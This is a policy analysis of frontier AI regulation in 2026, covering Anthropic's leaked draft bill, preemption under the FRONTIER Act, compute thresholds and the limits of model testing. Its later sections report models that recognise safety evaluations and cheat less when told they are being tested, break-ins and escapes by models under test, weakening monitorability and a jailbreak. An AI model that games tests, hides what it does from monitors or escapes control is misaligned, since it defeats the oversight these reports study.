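On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

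Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a court involved, because it had lost two products to a letter that no judge had reviewed. Court review beforehand could catch a mistake before it cost a company weeks of sales, but it would take time, and a model already helping attackers could do serious damage in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary act first and the court review the decision later. A compromise would allow an immediate order that expires within days unless a judge extends it.

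The objection about licences is stronger. Without licences, a company could choose a lenient evaluator, as it can under the September accord. Licensing would not guarantee good assessments, but the department could revoke the licence of an evaluator that repeatedly approved dangerous models.

The draft is clear evidence that a leading company was trying to shape the law, but there is much less evidence that company lobbying stopped a law from passing. The recorded objections in September came from politicians with their own reasons, such as Paul's concern about medical software and Cantwell's about weak standards. Lobbyists could have influenced the private talks without leaving a public record, and companies had helped to defeat California's first frontier bill and to delay Trump's June order. But the industry does not all want the same thing, since Microsoft asked for compulsory government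 tests.

### The price of a national standard

The longest-running dispute is about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Most companies and many Republicans prefer one national set of rules. Democrats such as Cantwell oppose giving up state laws for a weak federal standard, and safety groups want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. These are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. The July text sets no end date for the ban. Roll Call described it in September as lasting three years, which was the term in the June draft.

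States would keep some powers. They could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, could probably continue. State attorneys general could receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. The three areas do not clearly include emergency shutdown powers, which California is considering. Because the bill bars only "new substantive obligations", California might argue that the duties it already imposes remain in force.

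A more immediate problem is that the override would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have six months to set up a channel for incident reports and developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. If courts read the override broadly, developers could go months without an enforceable duty to report incidents to the state or federal government. Congress could fix this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

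In exchange for preemption, states would gain an emergency federal power to stop a model, which California's law does not give its officials. But they would rely on a single official to use it. If a Commerce Secretary opposed regulation and neglected the federal scheme, a state could sue over missing reports but could not replace the scheme with its own. The three-year limit in the June draft would have made Congress review whether the federal rules were working.

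### Who should judge a model

The sponsors also disagree about which institution should decide that a model is too dangerous. The NSA knows the most about hacking but works in secret. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has expertise in another of the gravest risks, but a mandatory programme there would need many new staff who understand AI. Licensed private assessors could grow faster than a government agency, but they would be paid by the companies they assess.

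Roll Call reported that Trahan wants responsibility to lie with the Commerce Department, "out in the open", not inside the national security apparatus. The FRONTIER Act reasonably balances openness with the need to keep some tests secret by requiring a public version of each assessment that gives reasons for anything left out.

Hawley argued that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that his bill would "put a little more process around it". This may be the easiest argument for a Republican to accept, because no one has to admit that the voluntary scheme has failed. According to Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote and warned that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

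The choice of agency also affects which committee controls the bill. Several committees share responsibility for AI, and their leaders compete for control, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by The New York Times. Warner is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee and would give the main role to an intelligence agency, but the Senate sent S. 5061 to the Commerce Committee. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a special Senate committee on AI with the power to subpoena executives.

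### After the elections

The November elections will give Democrats control of both chambers in January, Faisal reports. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The sponsors will lose little, because the bills had not progressed far. In September the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is expected to replace him as chair.

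Obernolte and Trahan have released a revised outline. Under it, a new Commerce Department office, led by a Senate-confirmed official, would oversee outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue. The office could order a company to correct serious risks. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released another bipartisan outline, the SAFE AI Act. No frontier bill has reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

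The change of control lets Democrats choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The sponsors' best chance may be to build on the accord that Trump signed in September. By signing it, he accepted that its measures might eventually become law, so he would find it harder to reject a bill that made its outside audits compulsory than one that let officials block a release.

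## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Congress had not passed any of its frontier bills by early December 2026, but governments had put nine other measures in place. None of the nine both checks a model for the dangers experts warned about and makes the developer wait for an official's approval. China's filing rule comes closest, but its purpose is to control content.

| Measure | Followed a warning? | Binding? | Before release? | Used so far? |
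|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order (2023–25) | General warnings | Yes, until Trump revoked it | Partly: reports on planned training, with no link to launch dates | Yes, a survey of companies in 2024 |
| Britain's testing institute (since 2023) | General warnings | No | Usually | Yes, on many models |
| China's filing rule (since 2023) | No, it extended content control | Yes | Yes | Yes, 868 services by April 2026 |
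| EU AI Act's rules on models (since 2025) | General warnings, in part | Yes | Notice and company tests, but no approval | Requests for information, no fines |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Unclear | Yes, but no fines in the first year | Risk management, but no approval | No model met the conditions when it took effect |
| California's SB 53 (2026) and New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | General warnings | Yes | Disclosure by launch day | Published company documents in California, no known penalty |
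| US order on model testing (June 2026) | A finding about one model | No | Yes, up to 30 days' access | Unclear, because reviews can stay secret |
| Export controls on Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | A finding about one model | Yes | No, three days after | Yes, for 18 days |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Break-ins by models under test | No | Controls during training, but no check on release | Partly, with the first deadlines at the end of December |

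Officials test models for dangerous abilities before launch mainly under two voluntary schemes, Britain's and the June order's. The binding Western laws mostly require companies to test their own models or document them. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself but has not announced doing so.

### What moved governments

Responses to the general warnings came slowly. Biden signed his order seven months after the open letter calling for a pause, and Britain announced its institute at about the same time. SB 53 took effect 33 months after the open letter, and the Commission could not enforce the EU's rules on models until 40 months after the letter. Reactions to particular models came much faster. The June order came eight weeks after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the letter that took Fable 5 offline came three days after the model's release, and the accord came ten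 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

Part of this difference comes from who was acting, because a president can sign an order much faster than a legislature can pass even an uncontested bill. Biden's order is the fairest comparison with the June order, and it still took about four times as long. All three quick reactions came from one administration within four months and concerned hacking, so they are weak evidence of how another government would react to, say, a model that was good at designing pathogens.

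The evidence about what caused the government to act is strongest for Fable 5. Nobody disputes that the Amazon researchers' jailbreak prompted the letter, though people disagree about whether it was a good enough reason. The evidence is also strong for the June order. Officials held meetings about Mythos Preview that spring, and the order resembles a response to that model because it covers only hacking ability and its early access for trusted partners follows what Anthropic had already done. An order prompted by general concern about AI would probably have listed more dangers, as Biden's did. The accord is harder to judge because the break-ins and an approaching election both gave the White House a reason to act.

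Most of the evidence that the warnings influenced the measures of 2023 comes from what leaders said. The British prime minister and the president of the European Commission both quoted the statement on extinction, and Biden's order named the same dangers as the warnings. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and governments would probably have done something that year without any open letter. The warnings explain what the measures covered better than they explain why governments acted at all.

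Governments don't always act on a finding about a model. In 2025 companies could not rule out that several new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and none of the measures in the table held those models back. In December 2026 a British minister rejected a new law five days after the country's institute reported that OpenAI's models had broken through its hardest test network. Mythos Preview may have had more effect because it had found thousands of real flaws in software that banks and governments use. The 2025 findings concerned only a possible risk, which governments can more easily put off addressing.

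The general warnings led to institutions that officials later used in responding to specific findings. Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes in 2023, and by 2026 each institute had staff who knew how to attack a model's safeguards. When officials wanted more tests of GPT-5.6 that June, they could send it to an existing institute.

### How much changes while a government waits

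Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the models improve. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

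2^(*t* / 3.6)

The rate used to be slower. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, estimates it at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025. The last column below rounds that up to two.

| Period | Length | Growth at today's rate | Growth at two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest government review under the June order | 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
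| Announcement of Mythos Preview to the June order | 8 weeks | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Average filing time in Beijing | 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Introduction of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53 | 23 months | 84 times | 14 times |
| Informal agreement on the EU's AI Act to enforcement of its model rules | 32 months | about 470 times | about 40 times |

The figure of 84 illustrates what a delay as long as California's would mean at today's rate, not what happened between February 2024 and January 2026. The true figure for those months was probably above 14, because progress sped up during them. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's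 earlier chart as four months, which would mean growth of about 54 times over 23 months.

Small errors in the doubling time compound over such long periods. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is reassuring about the trend, but a doubling time 10% longer or shorter would still turn an 84-fold increase into a 56-fold or 137-fold one.

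A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on the result. It found none on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Hacking is closer to programming than to designing evaluations, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. The time horizon is therefore probably a fair guide to how fast models improve at hacking, and a poorer guide to their progress in anything that depends on judgement or laboratory work.

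With those reservations, the figures support short reviews, since the time horizon grows by about a fifth during a 30-day check and the developer can continue its research meanwhile. They also count against putting technical details into a statute that takes two years to pass. This problem may get worse. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

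### Which models a law catches

The compute threshold is already outdated. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, explains his reasoning. Better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs, and Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model.

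A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside California's, New York's and South Korea's definitions. Biden's order would not have covered it, and neither would the FRONTIER Act before Congress. The EU's rules do cover it because their threshold is 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, which none of the laws with the higher threshold clearly allows.

In California the gap is smaller than it looks. A large developer that has trained even one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework, though it needs a release report only for models above the threshold. Kaplan also said only "most", and in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more operations than the threshold. If he is right, California's law still covers Anthropic and its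 strongest products. That may change soon, because Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. In that case, a developer could now match a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations with a run that only just reaches the threshold.

Legislators had some notice of this. In January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws in several countries assumed that models become more capable through larger-scale pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers.

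The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to 机器之心. David Sacks objected to the same figure in Anthropic's draft bill, arguing that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point if the threshold is used alone, since training at that scale gets cheaper every year. Adding a revenue test would address most of his objection by exempting startups regardless of what they train.

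Revenue is easy to check and hard to disguise, and using it as the threshold limits the paperwork to companies that can afford it. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A small laboratory with rich backers could train a model as capable as Mythos Preview, earn almost nothing from it and publish the weights. The largest companies would have to file reports on harmless models, unless the law combined revenue with another test, as SB 53 does.

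The accord has the simplest developer-based trigger, since it covers whoever signed it. This has one advantage over the other triggers, because a company's security and monitoring protect all its models, including those it never sells. It therefore makes sense to inspect the company instead of each product. But a list of six signatories leaves out many developers and will soon be out of date.

A capability trigger, such as the National Security Agency's secret hacking threshold, doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. But it depends on a test result, and the developer may be weeks from launch by the time there is one.

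OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something in between. Laboratories would agree on limits based partly on a model's "loss", which can be measured after pretraining and is lower the better the model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Pachocki meant this for companies, but legislators could adopt the same approach. Loss can be measured earlier than most dangerous abilities can be tested, and it reflects improvements in algorithms.

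Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 机器之心 reproduces figures that show this problem clearly in three OpenAI models. The score in those figures is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
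|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the three. Kaplan adds that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a better loss. A limit would also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic sells models that depend on that method and has an interest in how any limit is set, but OpenAI's numbers support the main objection.

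None of these triggers settles which event should start the duty. Most of the measures in the table focus on release, but the strongest models are now often unreleased. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the same index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest product. An unreleased model can still escape from a test or help to build its successor. California's confidential summaries and the accord's controls on training cover such models, but neither allows officials to test them.

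### When a model recognises the test

Capability triggers and laws that make testing a condition of release are only as good as the tests they rely on. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

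A model could notice a test and still behave normally, so the effect on its behaviour matters more than whether it notices. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs of test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

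*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence that told them the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But if a law barred the release of any model that cheated in more than 10% of attempts, Fable 5.2 would have failed on this task without the sentence and passed with it.

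The problem affects models from more than one company and country. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

A model's awareness that it is being tested most weakens tests of what it *will* do, such as whether it cheats or tries to escape. Tests of what it *can* do are more reliable, because a successful break-in demonstrates the ability whether or not the model believed the network was real. A model might in principle hide an ability by failing on purpose, but models did alarmingly well in the recent British tests.

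To allow for models that can recognize tests, a law could follow the advice of Järviniemi and colleagues and let a bad result delay a release, whether or not the model recognized the test, without letting a good result certify that the model is safe. Requiring up-to-date testing methods, as the EU does, would also work better than setting fixed pass marks. Of the nine measures, China's standard is the most vulnerable to a model that learns what an official test looks like, because it relies on question banks and pass percentages, though nobody has shown that a model has passed the filing that way.

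Monitoring a model in use might help with these problems, because real customers supply the situations. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some of them faster than Britain's institute had expected.

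A statute would also have to allow for the practical limits of testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own accident in July 2026 and could resume most of its testing only around the end of September (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during those weeks. If British law had made the paused tests a condition of release, ministers would have had to either delay the launch because of the institute's mistake or waive the rule for one of the strongest hacking models yet built.

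Even testers with unusual access may be unable to share what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's wish to keep that evidence from competitors was fair, but officials who relied on the published version would still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

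### Was it right to wait?

These weaknesses are the best argument for having waited. The joint American and British tests of o1 in 2024 used an early version of the model and gave imprecise scores. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence would have had to decide whether to license a major product on evidence like that. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when Kaplan disclosed how much of the frontier fell below its compute threshold, and a stricter law passed in 2023 would probably have used the same threshold.

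Singer and colleagues prefer laws that produce evidence. This is a good answer to the complaint that tests are immature, because testers improve by testing. Britain's institute built its hardest network after more than two years of examining real models. If governments had waited for good tests before asking for access, the tests would probably be worse today.

Those who favoured waiting can also point to false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models of a few years later, and a law written around it would have made little sense. Fable 5 may be a more recent false alarm, since weaker models could reproduce the exploit that alarmed the government.

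But in both cases the decision came before any independent body had published an assessment of the danger. OpenAI was judging its own model in 2019, and the Commerce Department acted within hours on evidence it did not show to Anthropic. The warning about Mythos Preview, by contrast, held up when outsiders checked it. False alarms are a reason to test a model before restricting it, because without tests officials have only the developer's word or a rival's phone call to rely on.

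Cost is a serious objection to refusing or delaying a release. The developer can lose a great deal of revenue, and its customers lose whatever the model would have done for them, including finding flaws in their own software. The objection is weak when a developer only has to tell the government about a training run. Biden's officials expected this to take each company a few hundred hours of work a year, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

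The argument from competition with China has the most influence in Washington. If American companies have to wait and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose a lead that matters for its security, and the most dangerous models might then come from a country whose laboratories it cannot inspect. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a month's review, because Chinese companies wait about two months for their own filings and American ones already keep strong models in-house. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, as 机器之心 reports. Anthropic is one of the companies with the most to lose, yet it evidently thought it could accept a delay longer than the government's whole review period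 under the June order.

The case for waiting is therefore good for licensing but poor for notice and incident reports. In 2023 nobody could have written a sound test for refusing a licence, but a duty to report a loss of control needed no such test. Because that duty was missing, California needed a subpoena in 2026 to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

An earlier law would not necessarily have been better. Even SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack only if training the escaped models had taken more than 10^26 operations.
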